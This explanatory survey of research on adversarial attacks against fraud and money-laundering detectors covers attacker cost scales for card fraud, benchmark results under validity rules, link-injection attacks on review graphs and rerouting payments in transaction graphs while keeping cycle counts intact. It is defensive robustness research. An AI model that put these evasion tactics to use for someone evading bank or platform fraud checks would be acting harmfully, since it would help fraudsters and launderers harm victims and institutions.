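- For a large group, such as all of a busy merchant's payments in the past month, one payment makes little difference. The method looks up the average value of the feature at the new hour.
- For a small group, such as payments on one card, a regression model predicts the new values from the original record and the length of the shift. Melo and colleagues trained it on exact values for shifts of between a minute and a week.

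The regression models predicted some features badly. Melo and colleagues removed those features from the detector, which had no significant effect on its performance.

They also assigned costs to raw changes instead of to calculated features, so using a new card costs the same no matter how many counts it resets. After interviewing fraud experts, they set a scale on which making every change to its maximum extent costs 100.

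| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time | Up to 18 |
| Amount | Up to 26 |
| New card number, same card details | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

Raising or lowering the amount has a cost for the attacker. A lower amount brings in less money, while finding a higher amount that works may take trial and error and get several cards blocked. Melo and colleagues describe the exact values as illustrative.

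The data for the card-fraud experiment came from a payment processor and contained about 180 million transactions. Melo and colleagues kept every card with a fraudulent payment and 5% of the others. After calculating the features, they used only the roughly 34 million payments made without the physical card, 1.2% of which were fraudulent. They trained a boosted-tree detector on the first ten weeks, adjusted it on the next four and tested it on the last six.

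Even random search succeeded about 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the budget. Its success rate jumped when the budget became large enough for a new card number, and again when it allowed a completely different card. A greedy search that compared every possible change at each step did better at nearly every budget. Another method took the features in random order and, like Universal Greedy, looked for the largest drop in score for the cost. It beat random search only at the largest budget.

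Melo and colleagues then trained the detector on altered frauds, attacked the updated detector and repeated the process. They measured performance by partial AUC, which covers only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest payments, because a bank can't investigate many more false alarms than that. Before this training, the detector had a partial AUC of 0.42 and caught 58% of fraud at a 1% false-alarm rate.

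Moderate attacks lowered the original detector's performance by about 30%, and the strongest reduced it to the level of random guessing. Training on propagated attacks prevented these losses but lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%. If its performance fell no further under attack, the detector trained this way would outperform the original overall once about 13% to 23% of frauds used a moderate attack. Any further loss would raise that threshold.

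The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from propagation, because it doesn't compare the detector with one trained on direct changes to the calculated features. The method also updates the features of only the altered payment. But that payment becomes part of the card's history and affects the features of the next one, which matters to a thief planning a series of payments.

### How the rules change the verdict

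The rules a test applies can matter as much as the model it tests. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for neural networks on tables, reports that ignoring domain constraints overestimates robustness and leads to poorer choices of model and defence. This is surprising because constraints take options away from the attacker. A likely explanation is that an attack designed without constraints produces mostly invalid records. If the test counts these as failed attacks, the model looks more robust than it is.

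*FraudBench* tests this directly by attacking the same model under four sets of rules:

- The attack can produce any vector within the distance limit.
- The same attack runs, but the test discards invalid records afterwards.
- The attack repairs certain broken rules after every step.
- The attack makes the same repairs but can't change features outside the attacker's control.

One repair recalculates a loan's monthly instalment when an attack changes the amount borrowed. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month has an instalment of about $332. If an attack lowers the loan to $9,000, the instalment must fall to about $299. Without the repair, the attack might leave the old figure or choose another impossible one.

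The next table shows results for a small neural network under the gradient attack CAPGD. The last column counts changed predictions whose altered records satisfy all the benchmark's rules, averaged over three runs.

| Data and PR-AUC without attack | Rules | PR-AUC under attack | Valid changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, 0.308 | None | 0.105 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Discard invalid records | 0.306 | 3.7 |
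| Loans | Repair | 0.105 | 2,071.0 |
| Loans | Repair and freeze | 0.105 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments, 0.433 | None | 0.075 | 0 |
| Online payments | Discard invalid records | 0.433 | 0 |
| Online payments | Repair | 0.079 | 93.7 |
| Online payments | Repair and freeze | 0.412 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments, 0.626 | None | 0.005 | 0 |
| Simulated card payments | Discard invalid records | 0.626 | 0 |
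| Simulated card payments | Repair | 0.440 | 17.0 |
| Simulated card payments | Repair and freeze | 0.501 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, an attack that repairs its records as it runs finds thousands of valid changes and reduces the model's PR-AUC to 0.105. When a fifth of borrowers default, that is close to the lowest possible value, and a random ranking would score about 0.20. Discarding invalid records instead of repairing them makes the model look almost unaffected.

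Freezing features didn't protect the loan model, because borrowers control enough of the features it relies on. With repairs alone, about 2,830 predictions changed, but only 73% of the altered records were valid. With freezing, about as many predictions changed and every altered record was valid, probably because the attack could no longer break rules involving the frozen features. But for online payments, freezing removed nearly all the valid changes.

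On online payments, no altered record was valid, so discarding the invalid records left none for calculating a score under attack. The reported 0.433 equals the score without an attack, which suggests that the test put the original records back. That score therefore doesn't show whether a better attack could produce valid records.

Even the strictest rules omit important real actions. CAPGD can change each processed feature by at most 0.1. The column for the current device type starts at 1 and the others start at 0, so after the largest permitted change the current type is still at least 0.9 and every other type is at most 0.1. The repair step picks the type with the largest value, so by the published formulas the attack can never change the device type. Kireev and colleagues list that change at $0.10, one of the cheapest in their price list.

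Freezing can also hide the effects of switching cards, since an attacker who cannot edit a count may still be able to reset it. The 4.3 valid changes on online payments are therefore not a reliable upper limit. *FraudBench* describes its distance limit as a stress test and leaves monetary costs to future work. It also counts a changed prediction in either direction, whereas a fraudster cares only about getting fraud approved.

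The rules also changed which model ranked first. In a separate attack that needs only the model's scores, the neural network did best on online payments without rules, with a PR-AUC of 0.109 against 0.037 for the boosted-tree model XGBoost. After the test discarded invalid records, XGBoost led by 0.548 to 0.432. But *FraudBench* didn't run attacks with repairs on the trees, so neither ranking shows which model would better withstand an attacker who follows the rules.

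The effectiveness of defences also varied by dataset. Under the strictest rules, training on attacked records raised the neural network's PR-AUC from 0.105 to 0.316 on loans and from 0.412 to 0.453 on online payments. On anonymised card data, where the benchmark could define no meaningful constraints, the same training lowered PR-AUC slightly, from 0.598 to 0.580. Averaging several models gave the best result on the card data, 0.794, but the worst on online payments, 0.030.

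### Moving reviews between accounts

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim tested real actions on the YelpChi reviews. Their attacker can move a review to another account, change its star rating or change when it appears. After each change, they rebuild every link that depends on it.

A new rating or date costs 1. As in the earlier scenarios, a fresh account costs 0.5 and one with a history costs 2 if identities are cheap, while either costs 25 if the platform verifies identities. The table gives AUC for three detectors that use links and for the same kinds of model without links.

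| Detector | Without links | With links, no attack | Cheap accounts, budget 2 | Cheap accounts, budget 5 | Verified accounts, budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.796 | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.746 |
| Neural network | 0.837 | 0.916 | 0.520 | 0.436 | 0.850 |
| Boosted trees | 0.935 | 0.959 | 0.777 | 0.749 | 0.935 |

With cheap accounts and a budget of 2, the graph neural network falls from well above its graph-free counterpart to little better than chance, and the boosted trees also lose their advantage. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim call this a trust trap, in which using links improves the detector on clean data but doesn't help under attack, and can even hurt. Verified accounts restore most of the neural network's performance, but the trees only match their graph-free counterpart.

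These attacks did much less damage than attacks that choose each link separately and assign it its own cost. With cheap identities and a budget of 2, the link-by-link attacks reduced the neural network to 0.043, the trees to 0.442 and logistic regression to 0.181. Part of the gap may arise because an attacker who picks individual links can choose the most innocent-looking neighbours, while moving a review to an existing account links it to all of that account's reviews, including unhelpful ones. The searches and costs also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of realism.

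The account-level search appears to have missed stronger attacks. With a budget of 5, logistic regression scored 0.762 when accounts were cheap and 0.746 when they were expensive. Lower prices can't leave an attacker worse off, so the true worst-case score with cheap accounts must be 0.746 or lower. The other figures may also be too optimistic.

### Training on impossible attacks

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic attacks, which are faster to generate, protects models well enough against realistic ones. They studied botnet traffic, text and Windows malware. Their realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the unrealistic ones. For malware, a realistic example took 45 seconds to generate and an unrealistic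 one took 0.002 seconds.

Training botnet detectors on unrealistic attack examples protected them against realistic attacks as well as training on realistic examples did. The unrealistic examples came from projected gradient descent, and none of them obeyed the rules of network traffic. The realistic ones came from FENCE, which adjusts related features together so that, for instance, total bytes still equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Before this training, the detector for one botnet, Neris, classified none of the FENCE examples correctly. Training with either attack raised this to 100%, and did the same for two other botnets whose detectors started with higher accuracy. Training on the unrealistic examples also reduced performance on ordinary traffic less.

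However, a score of 100% means only that FENCE stopped working, and a different realistic attack might still succeed. One of the three detectors was also poor from the start, with an AUC of 0.635.

The results for text were weaker. The unrealistic attack introduced misspellings such as "pKorly", and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms.

| Text data | Correct under TextFooler, ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on synonyms |
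|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

Generating four times as many misspelled examples didn't close the gap. For malware, unrealistic training brought little or no benefit.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences mainly by the direction in which an attack moves an example and how far, relative to the nearest real example of the class the attacker wants. In the malware tests, unrealistic attacks moved examples in different directions from realistic ones, and much less far. But these two measures don't clearly separate botnets from text. Realistic and unrealistic attacks were about as similar in direction for botnets as for text, and on two of the botnets FENCE moved examples roughly four times as far as the unrealistic attack. The range of examples an attack reaches may matter more for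 text, since the synonym attacks reached a wider range than the misspellings.

None of these tests involved payments. Switching cards resets many features at once, and small independent changes to each column are unlikely to imitate that. A bank that trains its detector on attacks that are quick to compute would therefore need to test it on realistic ones. This may be practical, since allowing changes to payment times made the attacks only about four times slower in the experiments by Melo and colleagues.

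## Changing links when each kind of link has its own price

A detector that uses links scores each record partly by its neighbours, so a fraudster who can't change a column may still lower the score by adding links to honest records or cutting links to accomplices. Some of these changes cost much more than others.

In the YelpChi tests in the last section, one action replaced many links at once. Most of the experiments by Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim use a simpler attacker, who adds and removes links one at a time and pays a separate price for each kind of link. This attacker is less realistic, but for some detectors one can calculate exactly how much damage the attacker can do with a given budget.

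### How neighbours enter a score

The usual method is to average the neighbours' features separately for each relation. A logistic regression then gives every average its own weights:

log-odds = w₀·x + w₁·x̄₁ + w₂·x̄₂ + … + constant

Here x is the record's own features, x̄₁ is the average of its neighbours' features in the first relation, and the w's are weights learned in training. In this model, each neighbour contributes a single number, which we call its score: its features multiplied by the weights for that relation. A positive score makes the record look more suspicious.

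Boosted trees can take the same averages as extra columns. A YelpChi review has 32 features and three relations, so the trees receive 128 columns instead of 32. In the version that Tang and colleagues tested, the analyst can repeat the averaging to include neighbours of neighbours. Only the trees need training, because the averaging has no parameters to learn.

A GNN learns how to combine the averages. Each layer multiplies the record's current vector by one matrix and the neighbours' average by another, adds the results, and replaces negative values with zero. With two layers, the record also receives information from its neighbours' neighbours. *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2017) introduced the R-GCN, which has a separate matrix for each relation, so sharing a card can count differently from sharing a merchant.

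### What one link changes

Suppose a record has d neighbours in some relation, with an average score of m. The attacker deletes k links to accomplices whose scores average a, and injects b links to records whose scores average z. The new average is

(d·m − k·a + b·z) / (d − k + b)

The numerator is the new total and the denominator is the new number of neighbours. If no neighbours are left, the detectors in these experiments use an average of zero.

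| Neighbours before | Change | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Inject one scored −2 | +1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Inject one scored −2 | +1 | 0.40 |
| 0 | Inject one scored −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | Delete an accomplice scored +3 | +1 | 0.33 |

A new neighbour has almost no effect on a record that already has thirty, while an isolated record takes on the new neighbour's score in full. Many fraudulent records are isolated. In YelpChi, 82% of fraudulent reviews are their author's only review in the data. In FDCompCN, a graph of Chinese listed companies, between 70% and 91% of the fraudulent companies have no neighbours, depending on the relation.

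### What a unit of budget buys

In the threat model of Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, the detector trains on the unaltered graph. Each fraudulent record then changes its own links, within its own budget B:

Σ (cᵣ⁺·bᵣ + cᵣ⁻·kᵣ) ≤ B

The sum runs over all relations. For relation r, cᵣ⁺ is the price of an injection and cᵣ⁻ the price of a deletion, while bᵣ and kᵣ are the numbers of injections and deletions the attacker makes. The attacker knows the detector and its weights, which records are accomplices, and which labelled records are honest. The record's own features stay fixed.

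To compare relations, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim use exposure, a limit on how far one unit of budget can move the score. For an injection in the linear model, it is

|z − m| / (cᵣ⁺·(d + 1))

For example, a review might have 30 same-month neighbours averaging +1 and no same-user neighbours, and a new neighbour in either relation would score −2. A same-month link costs 1, so its exposure is 3/31, or about 0.10. A same-user link costs 2, so its exposure is 2/2, or 1. Each unit of budget therefore does about ten times as much damage when spent on the same-user link, even though that link costs twice as much.

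For a neural network, the formula also includes the size of the relation's weight matrix and the most the final score can change in response. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim checked this version on a one-layer network in 15,590 combinations of record, relation and action. The measured damage never exceeded the limit but was typically less than 6% of it, so exposure is a poor estimate of the damage itself. Exposure ranked records fairly well by how much an injection would hurt, with rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.95 across the five graphs. It ranked them much less well for deletions, where the damage depends on which accomplices a record has.

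### The trust trap and its threshold

A detector falls into the trust trap from the last section when an attack removes the advantage that links gave the detector on clean data. The trap threshold is the smallest budget that allows such an attack.

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim illustrate the threshold on an artificial graph with an identity relation, a behaviour relation and a third, denser relation. Each fraudulent record has an average of four identity links, 3.2 of which lead to accomplices. The lowest-cost way to trap a linear detector is to delete those 3.2 links and add 0.72 behaviour links at a cost of 2 each. (The link counts are fractional because the calculation uses averages.) If deleting an identity link costs c, the threshold is about 3.2c + 1.45.

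| Price of an identity link | Trap threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 14.2 |
| 8 | 27.0 |
| 16 | 30.4 |

Doubling the price of changing an identity link from 4 to 8 nearly doubles the threshold, but doubling it again adds little, because above a price of about 9 the attacker spends less by disguising the other two relations instead. That costs 30.4 regardless of the identity-link price.

The same thing happens on YelpChi, where a linear detector that uses all three relations has a threshold of 1 whether identities are cheap or verified, because a link through a shared month or rating costs 1 in both cases. On Tolokers, a graph of crowd workers with only one relation, the threshold rises from 1 to 8 along with the price.

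The graph-free version of a detector is hard to beat because links don't always help, even when nobody attacks. In *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025), boosted trees that used a company's neighbours outperformed three GNNs, but beat the same trees without neighbours by only 0.02. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) found that on Elliptic, a graph of Bitcoin payments, a random forest without links reached an AUC of 0.934, versus 0.892 for the best model that used them.

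### Finding the worst set of links

For the linear detector, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim can calculate the most damaging attack exactly. Fixing the numbers of injections and deletions in a relation also fixes the denominator of the average. The attacker then does best to inject the candidates with the lowest scores and delete the accomplices with the highest. Trying every combination of the two numbers gives the lowest average the attacker can reach in that relation for each amount spent.

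Suppose a review has two same-user neighbours, both accomplices, with scores of +3 and +1, and four same-month neighbours with an average score of +1. Honest candidates score −2 in both relations. When identities are cheap, injecting a same-user link costs 2 and deleting one costs 0.5, while injecting a same-month link costs 1 and deleting one costs 4.

| Spent on the relation | Lowest same-user average | Lowest same-month average |
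|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

The budget must then be divided between the relations. With a budget of 2, spending everything on same-month links gives a total of 2 + 0 = 2, and spending everything on same-user links gives 0 + 1 = 1. Spending 1 on each gives 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, the lowest total, compared with 3 when nothing is spent. If there are more relations, the program stores the lowest total for each amount spent on the first two and then adds the third. This is dynamic programming, and it avoids checking every combination of links. It also gives the worst score at every budget up to the maximum in one pass, so the trap threshold follows from the same results.

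The calculation doesn't work for R-GCNs or trees, where the effect of one link can depend on the others. For these, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim use an attack they call exhaustive-greedy. It starts with 3,000 candidate neighbours for an R-GCN and 1,000 for trees. A third of them have the lowest fraud scores, a third have the most extreme features, and the rest are random. The attack calculates the score after each injection within budget and each possible deletion, then makes the change that lowers the score most. It repeats this until no change within budget helps or the score is already very low.

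"Exhaustive" refers to each step, not the whole search. Unlike Universal Greedy, the attack as described does not divide the improvement by the price. In the example above, the largest single drop comes from injecting a same-user link, which lowers that average from 2 to 0.67. This uses the whole budget and leaves a total of 1.67, far from the optimum of 0.4. To reduce the risk of such a poor result, the researchers also run other attacks, including one that follows gradients and one that tries many ways of dividing the budget, and keep the lowest score found for each record.

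### Results on five graphs

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim call their five main graphs real, although one, S-FFSD, consists of simulated card payments. For each graph, they define two price lists that differ in the price of one relation.

| Graph | Records | Share fraudulent or banned | Relation whose price differs | Cheap (inject / delete) | Costly (inject / delete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | 45,954 reviews | 14.5% | Same user | 2 / 0.5 | 25 / 25 |
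| Amazon | 11,944 reviewers | 6.9% | Similar review text | 1 / 0.5 | 8 / 8 |
| FDCompCN | 5,317 companies | 10.5% | Investment | 4 / 0.5 | 8 / 8 |
| S-FFSD | 77,881 payments | 17.7% of those labelled | Same card | 2 / 0.5 | 25 / 25 |
| Tolokers | 11,758 crowd workers | 21.8% | Shared task | 1 / 1 | 8 / 8 |

In all the other relations, injecting a link costs 1 and deleting one costs 2 or 4. The next table gives AUC for an R-GCN and for boosted trees with neighbour averages, both trained on clean data. The R-GCN's counterpart is an ordinary neural network.

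| Graph and detector | Without links | With links, no attack | Cheap prices, budget 2 | Costly prices, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi, R-GCN | 0.836 | 0.915 | 0.043 | 0.639 |
| YelpChi, trees | 0.935 | 0.960 | 0.442 | 0.924 |
| Amazon, R-GCN | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.739 | 0.594 |
| Amazon, trees | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.971 | 0.951 |
| FDCompCN, R-GCN | 0.715 | 0.631 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| FDCompCN, trees | 0.789 | 0.785 | 0.473 | 0.250 |
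| S-FFSD, R-GCN | 0.788 | 0.878 | 0.325 | 0.143 |
| S-FFSD, trees | 0.845 | 0.869 | 0.551 | 0.385 |
| Tolokers, R-GCN | 0.740 | 0.811 | 0.649 | 0.648 |
| Tolokers, trees | 0.734 | 0.818 | 0.524 | 0.524 |

An AUC of 0.043 is far worse than guessing. After the attack, a random fraudulent review on YelpChi scores below a random honest one about 96% of the time. If the site accepts false alarms on 1% of honest reviews, the R-GCN catches 0.1% of the fraud, while the network without links catches 17.8%. The trees with links catch 0.3%, and the trees without links catch 45.8%.

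Most of this damage must come from same-user links. When those links are too expensive to change, the R-GCN's AUC stays at 0.639, even though a budget of 20 lets the attacker add up to 20 links through shared months and ratings. When same-user links have a low price, the AUC falls to 0.043 with a budget of 2, which is enough for only one such link, and to 0.009 with a budget of 20.

On Tolokers, under attack with a budget of 2, the R-GCN's AUC rises with the number of links a banned worker has, from 0.103 for one or two links to 0.420 for three to nine and 0.743 for ten or more. Only the last group's AUC is as high as it would be without links. The two attack columns for Tolokers are almost identical because a budget of 2 at a price of 1 and a budget of 20 at a price of 8 both allow two changes.

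Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim tested six kinds of graph detector on the five graphs, with budgets of 2 and 20 at low prices and 20 at high prices, for 90 settings in total. A trust trap occurs when links first improve a detector's AUC by more than 0.002 and the detector then falls below its graph-free counterpart. They report that links gave this improvement in 60 settings, and that 58 of those became trust traps.

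FDCompCN adds nothing to the count of 58, because links didn't improve any detector there even without an attack. All six detectors still fell below their counterparts in every setting. An R-GCN trained on that graph still gives weight to the links even though they don't help it, and one injected link is enough to replace an empty neighbor average.

Some of the six were designed to resist fraudsters who disguise their links. One of these, CARE-GNN, selects neighbours that resemble the record. With cheap identities and a budget of 2, CARE-GNN's score on YelpChi fell only from 0.846 to 0.773, but that is still below the 0.836 of the network without links.

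### How close the attacks come to the worst case

Any known attack sets an upper limit on the detector's true worst-case AUC. The 58 traps are therefore certain, given the assumed prices and the attacker's knowledge, and stronger attacks could only make them worse. The two cases in which a detector kept its advantage are less certain. Both involve specialised GNNs on YelpChi with verified identities. The researchers did not run the exhaustive-greedy attack directly on these models, but only reused changes it had found for the R-GCN and the trees.

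The exact worst case is known for the linear detector, so comparing an approximate attack with it shows how much such an attack can miss. The figures below are for the artificial graph with cheap identities, where logistic regression that doesn't use links has an AUC of 0.702.

| Attack on the linear detector | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trying ways to divide the budget | 0.727 | 0.610 |
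| Reusing changes found for another model | 0.753 | 0.608 |
| Following gradients | 0.659 | 0.415 |
| Exact | 0.518 | 0.170 |

With a budget of 1, the detector that uses links already performs well below the one that doesn't under the exact attack. A defender who relied on either attack in the first two rows would instead conclude that links were still worth using.

On the R-GCNs and trees, the exhaustive-greedy attack lowered AUC by a median of 0.108 more than the earlier attacks had, but it still doesn't reach the worst case. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim tried every combination within the budget from a pool of 24 candidates on a sample of fraudulent records, and found a lower score for half of the records.

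They also calculated lower limits on the AUC by finding, for each fraudulent record, a score that no attack within the budget could push it below. For the trees on YelpChi with cheap identities and a budget of 2, the true AUC lies between 0.070 and 0.442. The gap between the two limits was more than 0.05 for 17 of 20 combinations of detector, graph and prices, so although the traps are well established, their depth is uncertain.

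### What the result assumes

Because the prices are scenarios, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim also drew prices at random, mostly between 0.25 and 16, and repeated the exact attack with budgets of 2 and 20. The linear detector was trapped in 95% of the 320 cases in which links had improved it. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on one particular list of prices, but it does require at least one useful relation to have a low price relative to the budget, which was true of most random lists.

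A platform can judge whether the break-even prices are realistic in its own circumstances. On YelpChi, a linear detector that uses only the same-rating relation would need prices 20 times higher to withstand an attack budget of 20. An injection would then cost 20 instead of 1, which is hard to imagine when the attacker only has to choose a star rating. The same-user relation would need prices ten times higher, which identity checks might achieve.

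The attacker's knowledge matters more. In one test, the attacker had no access to the detector and reused changes found on an R-GCN trained with different labelled records. With low prices and a budget of 2, the R-GCN on YelpChi fell to 0.237 and the trees to 0.742, both still below their counterparts. On Tolokers, both stayed slightly above their counterparts, at 0.755 and 0.737, and dropped below them only when the budget rose to 20.

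The comparison also favours detectors without links, because the attacker can't change a record's own features. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim relaxed this restriction by letting each feature move by up to 0.05 standard deviations. The score of the trees without links then fell from 0.933 to 0.749 on YelpChi and from 0.794 to 0.051 on FDCompCN. The trees with links did much worse on YelpChi, scoring 0.315 under the combined attack. But on Tolokers, the R-GCN scored 0.638 under the combined attack, slightly above the 0.630 that the network without links scored under the feature attack. Removing links doesn't protect a detector if a record's own features are just as easy to fake, and links that are expensive to change can help a detector withstand changes to those features.

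On YelpChi, attacks that choose individual links did much more damage than the attacks in the last section that moved whole reviews, so the figures here probably exaggerate what a fraudster could achieve.

### When every link costs the same

Most research on attacking GNNs counts changed links instead of pricing them. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such attacks in more than 453,000 experiments on six general-purpose graphs. Each added or removed link uses one unit of the budget. On Cora, a standard test graph, the best attack made a common GNN misclassify 32% of the targeted nodes with a budget of one link, compared with 13% for a simple baseline that chose links using the nodes' degrees and features.

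Ngo and colleagues also found that nodes with many links are harder to attack, probably because changing one link has less effect on an average over many. Earlier studies often chose targets that excluded most of these nodes, which made the attacks look stronger. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim avoid this problem by attacking every fraudulent record in the test set.

Limiting an attack by the number of links changed works well if all links are equally hard to change. On YelpChi, this method would give the same result for a site that verifies identities as for one that doesn't, although the R-GCN's AUC under a cost budget of 20 is 0.639 on the first and 0.009 on the second. A limit of two changes of any kind would allow same-user injections that are too costly for any attacker on the verified site. On the other site, it would exclude an attack that deletes four same-user links, even though this costs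 the same as two same-month injections.

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) also counts links equally, but its method can prove that no attack within the limit exists. The method expresses the GNN, the permitted changes and a wrong prediction as one set of mathematical constraints, and a solver then searches for values that satisfy all of them. If there are none, the prediction is safe. The method handles GNNs that average over each node's neighbours, and the paper tests it on fraud graphs from Amazon and Yelp.

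The analyst can also list which links the attacker can change. This amounts to pricing each link at either one or infinity. The same method should also work with separate prices, because the budget constraint would add up the prices of the changed links instead of counting the links, and would still be linear.

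## Rerouting payments in a transaction graph

In the last section, links joined records that shared a user, a card or a month, but in money-laundering data a link is usually a payment. Accounts are the nodes of the record graph, each payment is an edge from sender to recipient, and the detector scores the payments. Launderers move criminal income through several accounts to hide its source, so they can change the graph by sending a payment to a different account. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi et al., 2026) presents an attack that searches for the most damaging payments to reroute.

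### Many payments between the same two accounts

Suppose account A has paid account B $50, $400 and $9,000. The usual way to store a graph is an adjacency matrix, with a row and a column for every account. The entry for A and B is 1 if the matrix records only whether any payment exists, or 3 if it counts payments. If A sends the $9,000 to account C instead, the count for A and B falls to 2 and the count for A and C rises to 1. Rerouting the $50 would produce the same matrix, so the matrix can't show which payment moved. A multigraph avoids this by keeping each payment as a separate edge with its own amount, time and currency.

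Merging payments can also hide useful information from a detector. *MEGA* (Bilgi and Atasu, 2024) gives the example of finding the sender who contributes the most money. If one sender makes three payments of $4,000 and another makes one of $9,000, the second makes the largest payment but the first sends more in total. A network that pools all incoming payments in one step can't reliably distinguish the largest payment from the largest total. Bilgi and Atasu's network first summarises each sender's payments and then combines the summaries. On a graph of Ethereum payments, it detected phishing accounts with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 59%. Merging all parallel payments lowered the score to 53%, no better than an ordinary network's.

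Heijmans and colleagues tested their attack on simulated bank payments from IBM. According to *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023), which introduced these datasets, simulation allows every illicit payment to be labeled, whereas much real laundering is never discovered. In the two smallest datasets, about 91% of payments have the same sender and recipient as at least one other payment. Bilgi and Atasu found that this share is only 27% among illicit payments in one dataset and 38% in the other, so most of the payments a launderer would want to reroute are the only ones from their sender to their recipient.

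### Searching with probabilities

Heijmans and colleagues use an incidence matrix, which has a row for every account and a column for every payment. Each column contains −1 in the sender's row, +1 in the recipient's row and 0 everywhere else. The payments' amounts and times are in a separate table. A's three payments to B have separate but identical columns, so the attack can change one payment and leave the other two alone.

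Rerouting a payment changes its recipient by moving the +1 to another row, and leaves the sender, amount and time unchanged. A payment is either rerouted or not, and this binary choice has no gradient for an attack to follow, so the search uses probabilities instead. Let pⱼ be the probability that payment j is rerouted, and let Qⱼᵢ be the probability that account i is the new recipient if payment j is rerouted. The original recipient's entry becomes 1 − pⱼ, and the entry for any other possible recipient i becomes pⱼQⱼᵢ.

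The table shows the column for the $9,000 payment when p is 0.4 and the new recipient would be C with probability 0.75 or D with probability 0.25.

| Account | Original | During the search | A possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | +1 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The detector can score this fractional graph, so the attack can calculate how a small change in each probability would affect its score. It then adjusts all the probabilities in the most damaging direction.

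The attacker can reroute at most Δ payments, so the probabilities must add up to no more than Δ. After each step, the attack projects them to the nearest values within this limit, as projected gradient descent does. Suppose Δ is 1 and a step produces probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 for three payments. Projection subtracts 0.3 from each and sets the negative result to zero, which leaves 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

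Finally, the attack draws actual changes from the probabilities. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it would have a 24% chance of selecting both payments and exceeding the budget, so it allows only draws that stay within the budget. It then picks the new recipients, repeats the process 25 or 50 times, and keeps the version on which the detector performs worst.

### Working on one block at a time

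The smaller of the two IBM datasets has about 5.1 million payments and 515,000 accounts. Assigning a probability to every pairing of a payment with a possible recipient would require 2.6 trillion numbers.

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar problem in ordinary graphs, where the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of nodes. An attack that stored the full adjacency matrix needed about 20 gigabytes of memory for a graph of only 19,717 nodes. The paper's solution, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), considers one random block of possible changes at a time.

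In the version by Heijmans and colleagues, each block contains some of the payments and some possible recipients for each. Once at least half of the payments in the block have probabilities above zero, the attack replaces the half with the lowest probabilities with new random choices, which keeps the more promising changes while exploring others. After a set number of steps, it stops replacing payments and refines the ones it has. Memory use depends on the size of the block rather than the graph, but the attack may never try the best combination.

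### Preserving short cycles

If A pays B and B pays A, the payments form a two-step cycle. If A pays B, B pays C and C pays A, they form a three-step cycle. Launderers use both patterns, so a bank might count them and notice if the totals suddenly changed. Heijmans and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the attack's objective:

penalty = λ × [(change in two-step cycles)² + (change in three-step cycles)²] / 2n

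Here n is the number of accounts, and λ sets the weight the attack gives to cycles. The cycle counts come from the adjacency matrix M, with every entry above 1 reduced to 1 so that parallel payments count once. (During the search, a smooth function approximates this step.) The diagonal of M² counts the two-step routes that leave each account and return to it. The sum of the diagonal includes each cycle twice, once for each of its accounts, so dividing by 2 gives the number of cycles. For three-step cycles, the same calculation uses M³ and divides by 3. It fails for four steps because it would also count the route A–B–A–B–A, which only repeats a two-step cycle.

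If A has paid B three times and B has paid A once, rerouting one of A's payments doesn't change the number of cycles, because A's other two payments to B remain. Rerouting B's only payment removes the cycle. Since the penalty uses totals for the whole graph, the attack can make up for this by creating a cycle somewhere else. A bank that tracks individual accounts could still notice both changes.

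In tests on artificial graphs, a λ of 0.05 removed most of the change in cycle counts and reduced the attack's damage by less than one percentage point. Higher values weakened the attack and barely reduced the change any further.

### Results on artificial graphs

Each artificial graph has 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments, and the detector must find the accounts involved in eleven patterns. These include cycles of two to six steps and "scatter-gather". *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) describes scatter-gather as sending money to its destination through money mules, who pass on funds for someone else.

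Rerouting 10% of payments lowered the detector's average PR-AUC from 99% to 80%. After adversarial training, in which the detector learns from attacked graphs, it scored about 88% under the same attack and still about 99% without one. Training against attacks that rerouted only 0.5% of payments gave almost the full benefit. The damage varied greatly by pattern. PR-AUC for cycles of five and six steps fell from nearly perfect to below 60%, while scatter-gather suffered much less.

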